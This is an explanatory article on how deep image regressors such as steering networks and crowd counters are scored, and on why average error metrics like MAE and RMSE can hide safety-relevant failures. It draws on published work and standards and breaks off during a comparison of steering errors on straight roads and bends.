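# How deep image regressors fail in safety-critical perception, and how to evaluate them

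## Networks that turn images into numbers

A deep image regressor is a neural network that takes an image and returns a number on a continuous scale, or a grid of such numbers. The name comes from statistics, where regression means estimating a quantity. A classifier instead chooses a category from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a street, a classifier might return the label "pedestrian", while a regressor might estimate the number of pedestrians.

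Such a number matters for safety when a person or machine acts on it. For example, a regressor could estimate crowd density from a camera above a public square so that stewards know when to close an entrance. *Single-Image Crowd Counting via Multi-Column Convolutional Neural Network* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) cites crowd control and public safety as the purpose of counting from images, and opens with a New Year's Eve stampede in Shanghai in which it reports 35 deaths. The link to safety is more direct in driving, where a network that converts each frame from a forward-facing camera into a steering command moves the car many times a second, and nobody checks the individual commands before they take effect.

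### From a camera frame to a steering command

The classic steering regressor is PilotNet, which NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes it under the name DAVE-2.

Each frame enters the network as three planes, one for brightness and two for colour, and a first layer rescales the pixel values by a fixed rule. Five convolutional layers follow, each of which slides small grids of weights (five by five or three by three) across its input and records how strongly the patch under the grid matches the pattern in the weights. Later layers combine small patterns into larger ones. In PilotNet, the first two layers responded to the outline of an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled roads in its training images. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before, then reduce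 the results to a single number. The network has about 250,000 adjustable weights.

That number is 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres, not the angle of the steering wheel. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02 to the right and −0.02 to the left. On a straight road, r is infinite and can't be used as a training target, but 1/r is zero. Using 1/r also makes the label independent of a particular car's geometry.

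By late March 2016, NVIDIA's cars had recorded about 72 hours of video together with the driver's steering, which supplied the labels. During training, the network computes a steering command for each frame, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared difference between its commands and the driver's. The network learns to steer from these examples, without hand-written rules about lane markings or kerbs.

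Careful drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of returning to it, and a network trained only on these recordings slowly drifts off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added views from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated frames, each paired with the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. They also removed lane changes and turns from the data, and overrepresented curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. On a typical drive near NVIDIA's office in New Jersey, the car then steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

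By mid-2020 NVIDIA had replaced PilotNet's single steering command with a path, which a separate controller follows. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons for the change. The same steering angle takes different cars along different paths, depending on the car's dynamics, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. A steering angle also doesn't show where the car will go over the next few seconds, and engineers found it hard to combine with a separate obstacle-detection system. The training target for each path is 100 three-dimensional points spaced one metre apart. The network is still a regressor, but it now estimates about 300 numbers instead of one, and its errors are distances on the road.

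The team also changed the source of the labels. At first the target was the path the human driver had taken. Combined with the artificial shifts, this led to poor driving on real roads, so the team switched to the lane's centre line as marked by human labellers. Drivers in the recordings strayed from that line with a standard deviation of about 20 centimetres. The ground truth, the reference value used to judge predictions, was therefore partly a design decision, because two defensible references for the same frame could differ by about that much.

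### From marked heads to a crowd count

A detector counts the people in a photograph by finding each person and adding them up. This stops working when people hide one another, as they nearly always do in a dense crowd. One alternative is to train a network to predict the total directly from the image. This works better in crowds, but the output doesn't show where the people are, and for safety the location can matter more than the total. Idrees, Tayyab and colleagues (2018), in *Composition Loss for Counting, Density Map Estimation and Localization in Dense Crowds*, pointed out that an image can have a count within safe limits and still contain a spot of very high density, because walls, sky or empty road fill the rest of the frame.

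Most deep crowd counters estimate a density map, a grid laid over the image in which each cell holds the predicted number of people at that pixel. A single value, such as 0.004, means little by itself, but adding up the values in any part of the grid gives the predicted count for that part, and adding up all of them gives the total. The values are in people per pixel. Converting them to people per square metre, which is what a steward needs, also requires knowing how much ground each pixel covers.

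To make a map for training, annotators first place one dot on every head. A grid with a one at each dot and zeros elsewhere would already sum to the right count, but it is so nearly empty that networks learn badly from it. So researchers blur each dot into a small hill, using a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve whose total is exactly one:

F(x) = Σᵢ δ(x − xᵢ) ∗ G_σᵢ(x), with σᵢ = β · d̄ᵢ

Here xᵢ is the position of head i, δ is the dot, ∗ is the blurring operation, and G is the Gaussian, with width σᵢ. For crowded scenes, Zhang and colleagues set σᵢ = βd̄ᵢ, where d̄ᵢ is the average distance from head i to its nearest neighbours, and found that β = 0.3 worked best. A head whose neighbours are 20 pixels away on average gets a width of 6 pixels, and a foreground head whose neighbours average 100 pixels away gets 30. They used spacing in the image as a proxy for perspective, which cannot be determined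 from the photograph alone.

*CSRNet* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2018), for example, learns to reproduce such maps. Its front end consists of the first ten convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older image classification network, and starts from VGG-16's learned weights. The front end shrinks the image to an eighth of its width and height. Six further layers use dilated convolution, which spaces out the nine weights of a three-by-three grid to span a five-by-five patch. Each output can then depend on more of the surroundings without further loss of resolution. A last layer combines the resulting features into one map, and simple interpolation enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

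Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted map and the blurred one, pixel by pixel. This objective does not include the count, which Li and colleagues calculated afterwards by summing the map. They showed why the map is useful with three street photographs that each contain 95 people in quite different arrangements.

The map is also more arbitrary than the count, because it depends on how widely researchers choose to blur each head. *Revisiting Crowd Counting* (Khan, Menouar and Hamila, 2022) lists the blur widths that different teams used. For the same set of Shanghai street scenes, CSRNet's developers chose 15 pixels and those of another network, MobileCount, chose 4. An isolated head peaks about fourteen times higher under the narrower blur. Both maps give the same total, apart from some blur lost over the edge of the picture, so counts can be compared across blur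 widths but individual pixel values cannot.

CSRNet is now an older design. In their 2022 survey, Khan and colleagues listed transformers (networks that weigh every part of an image against every other part) among the new designs, along with new loss functions (the formulas that training minimises). In *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Single Image Crowd Counting*, Bai, Mao and Chan (2020) singled out DM-Count and SASNet as important recent methods. They also described networks such as S-DCNet that sort image features into ranges of counts, which reintroduces some classification.

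### Two ways to average the errors

Researchers score both kinds of regressor with the same two formulas. Write yᵢ for the true value in image i, ŷᵢ for the prediction, and N for the number of images:

MAE = (1/N) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

RMSE = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Crowd-counting papers, including those of Zhang and Li, usually report RMSE under the label "MSE", so readers who take the label literally will misread the tables.

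Suppose a crowd counter produces these five invented results:

| True count | Prediction | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | 4 | 16 |
| 200 | 195 | 5 | 25 |
| 300 | 306 | 6 | 36 |
| 400 | 395 | 5 | 25 |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 10,000 |

The absolute errors sum to 120, so the MAE is 24. The squared errors sum to 10,102 and average 2,020.4, and the square root of that average gives an RMSE of about 45. Without the last image, the MAE would be 5.0 and the RMSE 5.05. A different counter that missed by exactly 24 people on every image would have the same MAE of 24, but its RMSE would also be 24.

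The gap between the RMSE and the MAE shows how unequal the errors are, because the square of the RMSE equals the square of the MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors. Li and colleagues reported an MAE of 68.2 and an RMSE of 115.0 for CSRNet on a standard set of dense crowds, so the absolute errors had a standard deviation of about 93 people, larger than their mean. Some images must have had errors well above 68.2, though neither figure shows which ones.

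### The recurring datasets

The usual public test for steering is Challenge 2 of a self-driving project that Udacity, an online education company, started in 2016. The task is to predict the steering wheel's angle from video. *Deep Steering* (Chi and Mu, 2017) lists a training clip of 33,808 frames (about 28 minutes) and a test clip of 5,614 frames (less than five minutes), both at 20 frames a second. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the test contains far fewer than 5,614 independent situations. Teams also train on different amounts of data, so their results on this test clip are not always comparable. Chi and Mu used three clips with 404,916 frames in all, twelve times as many as the single training clip.

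Three collections of photographs dominate the crowd literature. Zhang and colleagues assembled the two parts of ShanghaiTech, taking Part A from the internet at random and Part B from busy streets in Shanghai. Idrees and colleagues built UCF-QNRF out of images from Flickr, web searches and footage of the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. Bai and colleagues give the range of counts for each:

| Dataset | Training / test images | Heads marked | Fewest to most per image | Mean per image |
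|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | 300 / 182 | 241,677 | 33 to 3,139 | 501 |
| ShanghaiTech B | 400 / 316 | 88,488 | 9 to 578 | 124 |
| UCF-QNRF | 1,201 / 334 | 1,251,642 | 49 to 12,865 | 815 |

A score on UCF-QNRF mostly measures performance on legible photographs that people chose to upload. Flickr supplied 306 of the 334 test images, and the Hajj footage supplied seven. The team removed blurred photographs and those taken from roughly head height, and cropped away regions where heads had become too hard to tell apart. Images from a camera in use are not filtered this way. Eighteen people marked and checked the heads in a procedure that took some 2,000 hours, so the dots are probably about as reliable as such annotations get. To divide the collection, the team sorted the images by count and put every fifth one into the test set, which gives training and test images almost the same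 spread of crowd sizes.

### Almost never exactly right

The share of answers that match the label is a natural first measure of a classifier's quality. This measure does not work for a regressor, because nearly every output differs at least slightly from the true value. If a public square holds 413 people, a density map that sums to 412.7 would count as wrong, just like one that sums to 250.

NVIDIA's 2016 simulator recorded a failure only when the simulated car strayed more than one metre from the centre of the lane, and it did not score individual predictions. Chi and Mu objected that such a test does not distinguish a steering error of 1 degree from one of 20, so they scored the size of the error instead. But the size of an error does not show whether it would have put the car in danger, which also depends on the car's speed, the width of the lane and how long the error lasts. An error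 of 20 degrees, or of 100 people in a crowd count, is a failure only if someone has set a limit on how much error is acceptable in that setting.

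## When a numerical error counts as a failure

An error is the distance between a prediction and the reference value. It becomes a failure when it exceeds the tolerance, which is the largest error that the surrounding system can handle without danger. A failure that can cause harm is a hazard. Suppose that stewards close the entrance to a square once it holds 450 people, and that they can tolerate a count that is wrong by up to 20. A count of 405 when 413 people are present has an error of 8, which is within the tolerance. A count of 240 when 200 people are present has an error of 40, which is a failure but a harmless one, because the entrance should stay open either way. A count of 425 when 465 people are present also has an error of 40, but it is a hazard because the stewards keep admitting people to a square that is already too full.

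The tolerance also has to match the rule for acting on the number. A report of 440 when 455 people are present is within the tolerance of 20, yet the entrance stays open. An error of 20 is acceptable only if the stewards close the entrance when the reported count reaches 430.

### From a weak network to a dangerous manoeuvre

Carmakers make similar distinctions under ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that covers dangerous behaviour by vehicles in which nothing has broken. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard's chain of cause and effect for neural networks. The chain starts with a functional insufficiency, a weakness in the network such as an inability to recognise signs unlike those in its training images. A triggering condition, such as an unfamiliar stop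 sign, exposes the weakness. This causes an output insufficiency, in which the network does not recognise the sign. That may lead to hazardous behaviour, such as the car not stopping.

A wrong output does not always put people in danger. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

Abrecht and colleagues had in mind networks that detect objects or label pixels, but the chain also applies to networks that steer. For example, heavy rain can expose a weakness in a steering network trained only in sunshine, so that the network underestimates a bend and the car leaves its lane. On a wide, empty road, the same underestimate might do no harm.

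It is harder to say where the output insufficiency begins when the output is a number. Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that the best steering angle for a new scene is generally unknown, and that even if it were known, it would be hard to decide in advance how large a difference counts as wrong. They therefore define misbehaviour as the whole system breaking its requirements because of the network's outputs. They studied collisions and departures from the road, but their definition also covers uncomfortable driving, such as jerky steering.

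This definition concerns what people care about, but applying it requires a moving car, real or simulated. To judge predictions on recorded images, developers still need an error tolerance in the output's units.

### Deriving a steering tolerance

A steering tolerance depends on how far the car can safely move sideways and how soon something will correct it. A car whose front wheels point δ degrees away from straight ahead follows a circle of radius L / tan δ, where L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. Suppose that the road is straight but the network holds the wheels at δ. After t seconds at speed v, the car has moved sideways by about

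y ≈ (vt)² · tan δ / (2L)

and solving for the time gives

t ≈ √(2Ly / tan δ) / v

A car with a wheelbase L of 2.7 metres is moving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a constant error of 1 degree at the road wheels. It drifts sideways by y = 1.5 metres after travelling √(2Ly / tan 1°) = √(8.1 / 0.0175) ≈ 21.5 metres, which takes about 1.1 seconds.

The steering wheel turns much further than the road wheels. With a gearing of 15 to 1, an error of 1 degree at the steering wheel is only 0.067 degrees at the road wheels, and the same drift takes about 4.2 seconds. An error of 1 degree is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which wheel it refers to. PilotNet avoids this ambiguity because it outputs 1/r, so the error in its output replaces tan δ / L in the formula.

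The formula also works in reverse. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, treated a departure of about 1 metre from the centre of the lane as safe and allowed 2.7 seconds for it to develop, a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to brake. With these two values, the formula gives the following limits for a constant error:

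| Speed | Tolerance at the road wheels | Tolerance at the steering wheel (15 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.61° | 9.2° |
| 72 km/h | 0.11° | 1.6° |
| 108 km/h | 0.05° | 0.7° |

The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed, so a network accurate enough for a residential street may be far too inaccurate for a motorway.

Ul Haq and colleagues set a looser limit of about 2.5 degrees for 30 km/h. That figure fits a car driving in a straight line at 2.5 degrees to the lane. If the network instead held the road wheels 2.5 degrees off, the car would drift about 4 metres in the same 2.7 seconds. However, they applied the limit to the average size of the error over a whole drive, during which errors to the left and right partly cancel.

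The duration of a steering error matters as much as its size. At 20 metres per second, an error of 1 degree at the road wheels that lasts for one frame (a twentieth of a second) turns the car by about 0.4 degrees. Without correction, the car would then take more than 11 seconds to drift 1.5 metres, compared with 1.1 seconds if the error persisted. A steering tolerance should therefore specify an angle, a speed and a duration. The formula ignores tyre slip and the time the wheels take to turn, so it gives only a first estimate, which developers should check in a simulator or on a track.

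### How researchers have set the limit

Some researchers count a prediction as a failure when its error exceeds a fixed angle. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, used a limit of 0.18 radians (10.3 degrees), taken from earlier work, to test Autumn, a steering network from the Udacity challenge. They counted 7,169 failures in 45,406 test images, or about 16%. The limit is not entirely clear, because they describe applying it to the squared error, which, taken literally, would allow errors of up to 0.42 radians (24 degrees).

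A fixed angle threshold is easy to apply and is the same for every network, but it doesn't account for speed or how long the error lasts. At 30 km/h, a constant error of 10.3 degrees at the road wheels moves a car 1.5 metres sideways in 0.8 seconds. The same error at the steering wheel takes about 3.1 seconds to move the car that far.

*DeepTest* (2017) describes a tool that adds fog, rain and other changes to recorded road images and checks whether a network still steers properly. It ties the limit to the network's own accuracy. A prediction on an altered image passes if

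(human label − prediction)² ≤ λ · MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images and λ is a number that the tester chooses. Taking square roots shows that the largest permitted error is √λ times the network's own RMSE. A less accurate network can therefore pass with larger errors:

| Network | MSE on unaltered images | Largest error that passes at λ = 5 | In degrees, if 1 means 25° |
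|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 0.50 | 12.5° |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 0.55 | 13.7° |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 0.71 | 17.7° |

A 15-degree error would count as a failure for Rambo but not for Epoch, although it would steer the car the same way in both cases. DeepTest retrained Epoch with foggy and rainy images, which reduced its MSE from 0.10 to 0.09. Under the rule, Epoch's error limit would then fall to 16.8 degrees, even though the road had not changed.

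The degree values in this table are uncertain. DeepTest lists Chauffeur's published score of 0.06 as an MSE, while Ul Haq and colleagues list it as an RMSE of 0.058. If all three scores are RMSEs, the limits drop to between 2.8 and 5.6 degrees, and Epoch's is still the widest.

The choice of λ also largely determines how many failures the tool reports. For rain, the total across the three networks was 6,133 at λ = 1, 741 at λ = 5 and 63 at λ = 10. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) reused the rule with λ = 3 and described λ as reflecting a user's tolerance. But the user chooses only the multiplier, and the network's own errors determine the quantity it multiplies. The rule is reasonable for detecting whether rain makes a network worse than usual, but it can't show that the network's usual performance is safe.

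Ul Haq and colleagues also limited how far a simulated car could stray from the centre of its lane. They accepted a maximum distance below about 1 metre and treated 1.5 metres as a clear safety violation. NVIDIA's simulator used a similar limit of 1 metre. This is the most defensible of the three rules because it is the same for every network and accounts for speed, how long errors last and whether they cancel out. However, it can only be used when the network steers during testing, and it misses collisions that happen while the car is centred in its lane.

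### The missing unit in the Udacity labels

All of these comparisons assume that the unit of the output is known, but for the Udacity data it is unclear. The labels mostly lie between −1 and 1, and Ul Haq and colleagues could not find an explicit statement of their unit. They followed DeepTest, which gives the car's maximum steering angle as 25 degrees in either direction and reads a label of 1 as 25 degrees. But Attaoui and colleagues stated their limit for Autumn in radians.

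On the first reading, an error of 0.2 is 5 degrees. In radians it is 11.5 degrees, more than twice as much. There is also some confusion about which wheel the labels describe. DeepTest defines the angle at the front wheels, whereas the challenge asked for the angle of the steering wheel. For a car at 30 km/h, the formula gives these times for a constant error of 0.2 to cause a drift of 1.5 metres:

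| Reading of 0.2 | Angle at the road wheels | Angle at the steering wheel (15 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 means 25° | 1.2 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Radians | 0.8 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

The ambiguity prevents anyone from judging whether a network is good enough. Komanda, another network from the challenge, had a reported RMSE of 0.048, which could mean 1.2 or 2.8 degrees. Researchers could still rank networks on the same data, which may be why they tolerated the ambiguity for so long.

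Developers can check a dataset like this against a bend whose radius they know from a map. For a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase, a bend with a 50-metre radius requires a steering angle of about 3.1 degrees at the road wheels, or 46 degrees at the steering wheel. The label should be about 0.12 if it gives the road-wheel angle in units of 25 degrees, or about 0.81 if it gives the steering-wheel angle in radians.

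### Errors with unequal costs

MAE and RMSE treat an error of +50 and an error of −50 as equally bad. For a crowd counter they usually aren't. Reporting 50 people too many may close an entrance early, while reporting 50 too few may leave it open as the crowd approaches a dangerous density. Developers can express the difference with an asymmetric loss, which charges a different price for each direction:

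loss = a · (y − ŷ) if the prediction ŷ is below the true value y
loss = b · (ŷ − y) if the prediction is at or above it

Suppose the network can barely distinguish ten images whose true counts are 380, 390, 400, 410, 420, 430, 440, 450, 460 and 520. If it predicts 430 for all of them, its MAE is 30. If it predicts 460, its MAE is 42. With a = 9 and b = 1, each missed person adds nine times as much to the loss as each extra one, so the average loss is 150 for the prediction of 430 and 90 for 460. A team that selects networks by MAE would therefore reject the safer predictor.

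In general, this loss is lowest when the true value exceeds the prediction in a fraction b / (a + b) of cases, here one in ten. The ratio of a to b depends on a judgement about consequences that no dataset of photographs contains. Overcounting can also do harm, because closing an entrance can push people into a narrower street, and stewards may start to ignore a counter that raises too many false alarms.

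For steering, the more dangerous direction of error changes from one scene to the next. Drifting left may lead into oncoming traffic on one road and onto an empty verge on another. Fixed penalties for left and right errors would therefore not help, and the penalty would have to depend on what is beside the car.

The same error can also do more harm in one image than in another. Abrecht and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually define risk as exposure (how often a situation occurs) multiplied by severity (how bad the outcome would be). Standard training losses give every example the same weight, so they capture frequency but not severity. Developers can correct for this by giving severe cases more weight or by including more of them in the training data. The same weighting makes sense when they evaluate the finished network, since otherwise a thousand easy images can outweigh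 the few in which someone could get hurt.

### When the reference is wrong

A numerical error means little if the reference value is unreliable. In the Udacity test clip, Ul Haq and colleagues interpreted steering angles above 3 degrees as real bends and smaller ones as the driver's natural fluctuations, which occurred even on straight road. If the unit is degrees, as they took it to be, the MAEs they measured were 0.9 for Autumn, 1.0 for Komanda and 1.4 for Chauffeur, all within the range of those fluctuations. Some of the measured error probably comes from the driver, and the difference between Autumn and Komanda is too small to mean much.

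If the fluctuations in the labels are random and unrelated to the network's errors, they add to the squared error:

measured RMSE² = true RMSE² + s²

where s is the standard deviation of the fluctuations. With s at 1 degree, a perfect network would score an RMSE of 1 degree, and a network with a true RMSE of 1 degree would score 1.4. Noise of this kind makes a network look worse than it is.

Missed heads in a crowd photograph can have the opposite effect. Annotators tend to miss people who are small, blurred or half hidden, especially where the crowd is densest. If they mark only 950 of the 1,000 people in a photograph, a network trained on similar labels may learn the same omissions and predict 950, which earns a perfect score despite missing 50 people. A better network that predicts 1,000 gets an error of 50. More photographs labelled the same way won't reveal the problem, because the training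 and test labels share the same flaw.

Developers can estimate the size of labeling errors by having several people label the same images independently. If two careful annotators typically differ by 40 people, developers cannot use their labels to tell whether a crowd counter is accurate to within 20. Annotators who agree closely may still overlook the same hidden people, so a count from another source, such as a venue's gates, is a valuable check.

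### What standards and laws require

The most specific standard for AI in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024). It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour that results from output insufficiencies in AI components, systematic errors, and random hardware errors. It is meant to help manufacturers argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. According to the draft's abstract, ISO intended it to cover the derivation of safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, and the evidence for the safety argument. The document does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. It also sets no minimum accuracy, so manufacturers have to derive the tolerance themselves and defend it.

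ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full international standard. ISO moved it to the stage "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. ISO 21448 remains relevant alongside it. Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles once they are on the road.

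In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to evaluate a trained model on separate test data and to quantify how well its performance will carry over to new data. The paper is non-binding guidance, and like the ISO documents, it leaves the acceptable error to the safety assessment of the particular aircraft system.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is broader. Once its duties apply, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, maintain it throughout the system's life, and declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Cars and aircraft mostly fall outside the article, because the Act leaves them to their own approval laws and only requires the EU to take its AI requirements into account when adding AI rules to those laws. Article 15 does not specify a numerical limit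 or a metric, so a provider could declare an MAE of 24 people for a crowd counter without revealing how often its count is off by 100.

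## What average error hides

A crowd counter can miss 30 of the 100 people in a photograph and mistake patches of foliage for 30 others. Its density map still sums to 100, so its error on that image is zero under both MAE and RMSE.

The two mistakes cancel out only in the total. The 30 people the counter missed may be standing in the densest part of the crowd, where stewards most need the map to be right. The correct total also depends on the trees having leaves, so the same counter could report 70 in winter.

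### Separating people from background

Modolo, Shuai and colleagues (2020) measured how much this happens in *Understanding the impact of mistakes on background regions in crowd counting*. The dots in crowd datasets don't show head size, so the team estimated it by running a head detector and matching its results to the dots. They assumed a diameter of 15 pixels for heads that the detector missed. They then drew a circle of twice the estimated diameter around each dot, and treated everything inside the circles as people and the rest as background.

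The team also tried circles of other sizes. When the circles were only as large as the head, errors were very large in both regions, partly because annotators placed some dots on chins and others on foreheads, and because the networks spread their predictions slightly beyond the head. Doubling the diameter removed much of this problem without including too much real background.

The team compared several networks, including the original CSRNet and their own version, CSRNet+, which produces sharper maps. They used the two parts of ShanghaiTech, UCF-QNRF, WorldExpo'10 (surveillance footage from the 2010 Shanghai Expo) and GCC (15,212 computer-generated scenes). For each image, they added up the predicted map separately inside and outside the circles:

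| Test set | Network | Background MAE | People MAE | Whole-image MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | CSRNet+ | 18.4 | 60.0 | 64.9 |
| ShanghaiTech B | CSRNet+ | 5.0 | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| ShanghaiTech B | CSRNet | 24.2 | 24.9 | 9.6 |
| UCF-QNRF | CSRNet+ | 42.0 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| WorldExpo'10 | CSRNet+ | 10.2 or 11.2 | 11.2 or 10.2 | 8.7 |
| GCC | CSRNet+ | 17.7 | 79.9 | 81.2 |

Modolo and colleagues attribute 18–49% of total error to the background. The range matches the background MAE divided by the sum of the background and people MAEs, which gives 18% for CSRNet+ on GCC and 49% for CSRNet on ShanghaiTech B. Their tables are inconsistent about which WorldExpo'10 figure is the background MAE. If it is 11.2, the background's share of the error on that dataset is 52%, slightly above the published range.

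On ShanghaiTech B, the whole-image scores of CSRNet and CSRNet+ differ by only half a person, but CSRNet's background error is almost five times as large. To see how this is possible, let a be the error on people in one image and b the error on the background, both with their signs. The whole-image error is |a + b|. If a is −30 and b is +30, the whole-image error is zero, although the two errors add up to 60 when their signs are ignored. Averaged over a test set, the number of people per image that cancel out in this way is

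cancelled = (people MAE + background MAE − whole-image MAE) / 2

This comes to about 20 people per image for CSRNet and 3 for CSRNet+, in a dataset whose images contain 124 people on average.

Modolo and colleagues found that CSRNet locates people imprecisely and produces flatter maps. If the prediction for a real person spills over the edge of the circle, the spill is counted as an error twice, once as missing from the people and once as extra on the background. CSRNet's background error of 24 people therefore does not mean that it falsely detected 24 people in the trees and walls of a typical street. The spill matters little to a steward who needs the total for a whole square, but it matters more when the count is for a narrow gateway.

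### Counting people in empty scenes

Photographs without people avoid this ambiguity, since any count above zero is an error. The team tested CSRNet+, with and without an added segmentation branch, on 1,468 such images from ADE20K, a varied collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. The branch learns to separate people from background. Its three convolutional layers output a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the network multiplies its density map by these values to suppress predictions on the background.

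| Training data | Average count, CSRNet+ | Average count with the branch |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-QNRF | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| ShanghaiTech B | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| ShanghaiTech A | 27.6 | 19.7 |
| WorldExpo'10 | 45.1 | 36.0 |

Without the branch, the network trained on WorldExpo'10 predicted a total of about 66,000 people in a collection of images that contained none. The network trained on ShanghaiTech B had a background error of only 5.0 on its own test set, but the streets there resemble those in its training images, so the score was little guide to how it would respond to other scenes.

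Among the networks without the branch, the one trained on the synthetic GCC images had the lowest average, 3.2. But it undercounted badly in real photographs, with a people MAE of 235 on ShanghaiTech A, compared with 60 for the network trained on that dataset. A counter that always returned zero would do even better on empty scenes, so the test is informative only alongside the error on people.

The segmentation branch also improved results on ordinary crowd images, reducing background error by 10–43% and error on people by 2–26% across the five crowd datasets. On ShanghaiTech A, background error fell by 19%, but whole-image MAE fell by only 3.5%, from 64.9 to 62.6. A team that looked only at whole-image MAE could dismiss the branch as a minor improvement.

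Newer networks may be much better at ignoring empty backgrounds. *DCA-MoE* (Wang, 2026) shows predicted counts of 0.0 to 0.7 for a stadium corner, a field of flowers, an empty classroom and a patch of gravel. But these four examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often the network fails on empty scenes.

### Checking the count in each part of the image

Another way to expose cancellation is to divide the image into a grid and score each cell. The grid average mean absolute error (GAME), which crowd researchers borrowed from vehicle counting, is

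GAME(L) = (1/N) Σₙ Σₗ |ŷₙₗ − yₙₗ|

where N is the number of images, l runs over the 4ᴸ equal cells of each image, and yₙₗ and ŷₙₗ are the true and predicted counts in cell l of image n. GAME(0) uses the whole image as one cell and is the same as MAE. GAME(1) uses four cells, GAME(2) sixteen and GAME(3) sixty-four.

For the photograph with the trees, the four cells might look like this:

| Cell | True count | Prediction | Absolute error |
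|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (trees) | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Top right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Bottom right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Whole image | 100 | 100 | 0 |

GAME(0) is 0, but GAME(1) is 60, made up of the 30 missing people and the 30 in the foliage.

A finer grid can never give a lower GAME, because errors that cancel within a large cell may fall into different small ones. Shivapuja, Gopinath and colleagues (2022), in *Counting in the 2020s*, report the following results for GenLoss, a density-map counter:

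| Test set | Whole image | 4 cells | 16 cells | 64 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | 68.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 | 116.1 |
| ShanghaiTech B | 8.8 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 22.8 |

On ShanghaiTech B, the error with 64 cells is 2.6 times the whole-image error. Some of the increase is again harmless, because a prediction a few pixels away from a person can land in the next cell. Cells of equal size in the image also cover different amounts of ground, so one near the top may contain half a public square while one near the bottom contains a few paving stones. For a fixed camera, developers could replace the grid with areas that matter to stewards, such as each entrance.

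GAME adds the errors of all the cells. Khan and colleagues list a similar measure, patch mean absolute error, which divides that sum by the number of cells and would be 15 in the example. Figures from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same version.

### Keeping the sign

MAE also discards the direction of each error. A counter that is always 20 people short has the same MAE as one that is 20 short on half the images and 20 over on the rest. The mean signed error, the average of ŷ − y, is −20 for the first and 0 for the second. Developers can correct the first by adding 20 to every count, but the second needs a better network. The mean signed error should accompany MAE rather than replace it, because errors of opposite sign can cancel across images.

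Steering errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so an error that alternates between left and right from frame to frame is less dangerous than a constant one with the same MAE. Averaging the signed error over each second or each bend would distinguish the two cases, but averaging it over a whole drive could hide a pull to the left on some bends and to the right on others.

### Dense crowds and straight roads

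The overall MAE is a weighted average of the MAEs of different groups of images:

MAE = Σₖ pₖ · MAEₖ

where pₖ is the share of images in group k. A group can dominate the result because its errors are large or because it contains most of the images. Crowd datasets tend to have the first problem and driving datasets the second.

Bai and colleagues give a range of 0 to 20,033 people per image for NWPU-Crowd, a large collection of 5,109 photographs, with a mean of 418. Suppose that two counters process 100 images, of which 95 show 100 people each and five show 10,000 each:

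| | Counter A | Counter B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each sparse image | 10 people (10%) | 20 people (20%) |
| Error on each dense image | 1,000 people (10%) | 800 people (8%) |
| MAE | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| RMSE | 224 | 180 |
| Mean percentage error | 10% | 19.4% |

The five dense images contribute 50 of the 59.5 people in counter A's MAE. Counter B's errors are twice as large on 95% of the images, yet it has a lower MAE and a much lower RMSE. For a camera watching a station entrance that never holds more than 200 people, counter A is the better choice.

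The same imbalance occurs in small test sets. *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (2026) provides 167 labelled frames from nine videos of the Hajj. Seven videos show about 56 to 330 people per frame, while one shows about 1,700. A 10% error on a frame from that video is about 170 people, which is more than the whole crowd in some of the other frames.

In a driving dataset, most frames show nearly straight road. Suppose that 95% of them do and that two networks make these errors at the steering wheel:

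| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on straight road | 0.5° | 0.8° |
| Average error on bends | 4.0° | 1.0° |
| MAE | 0.68° | 0.81° |

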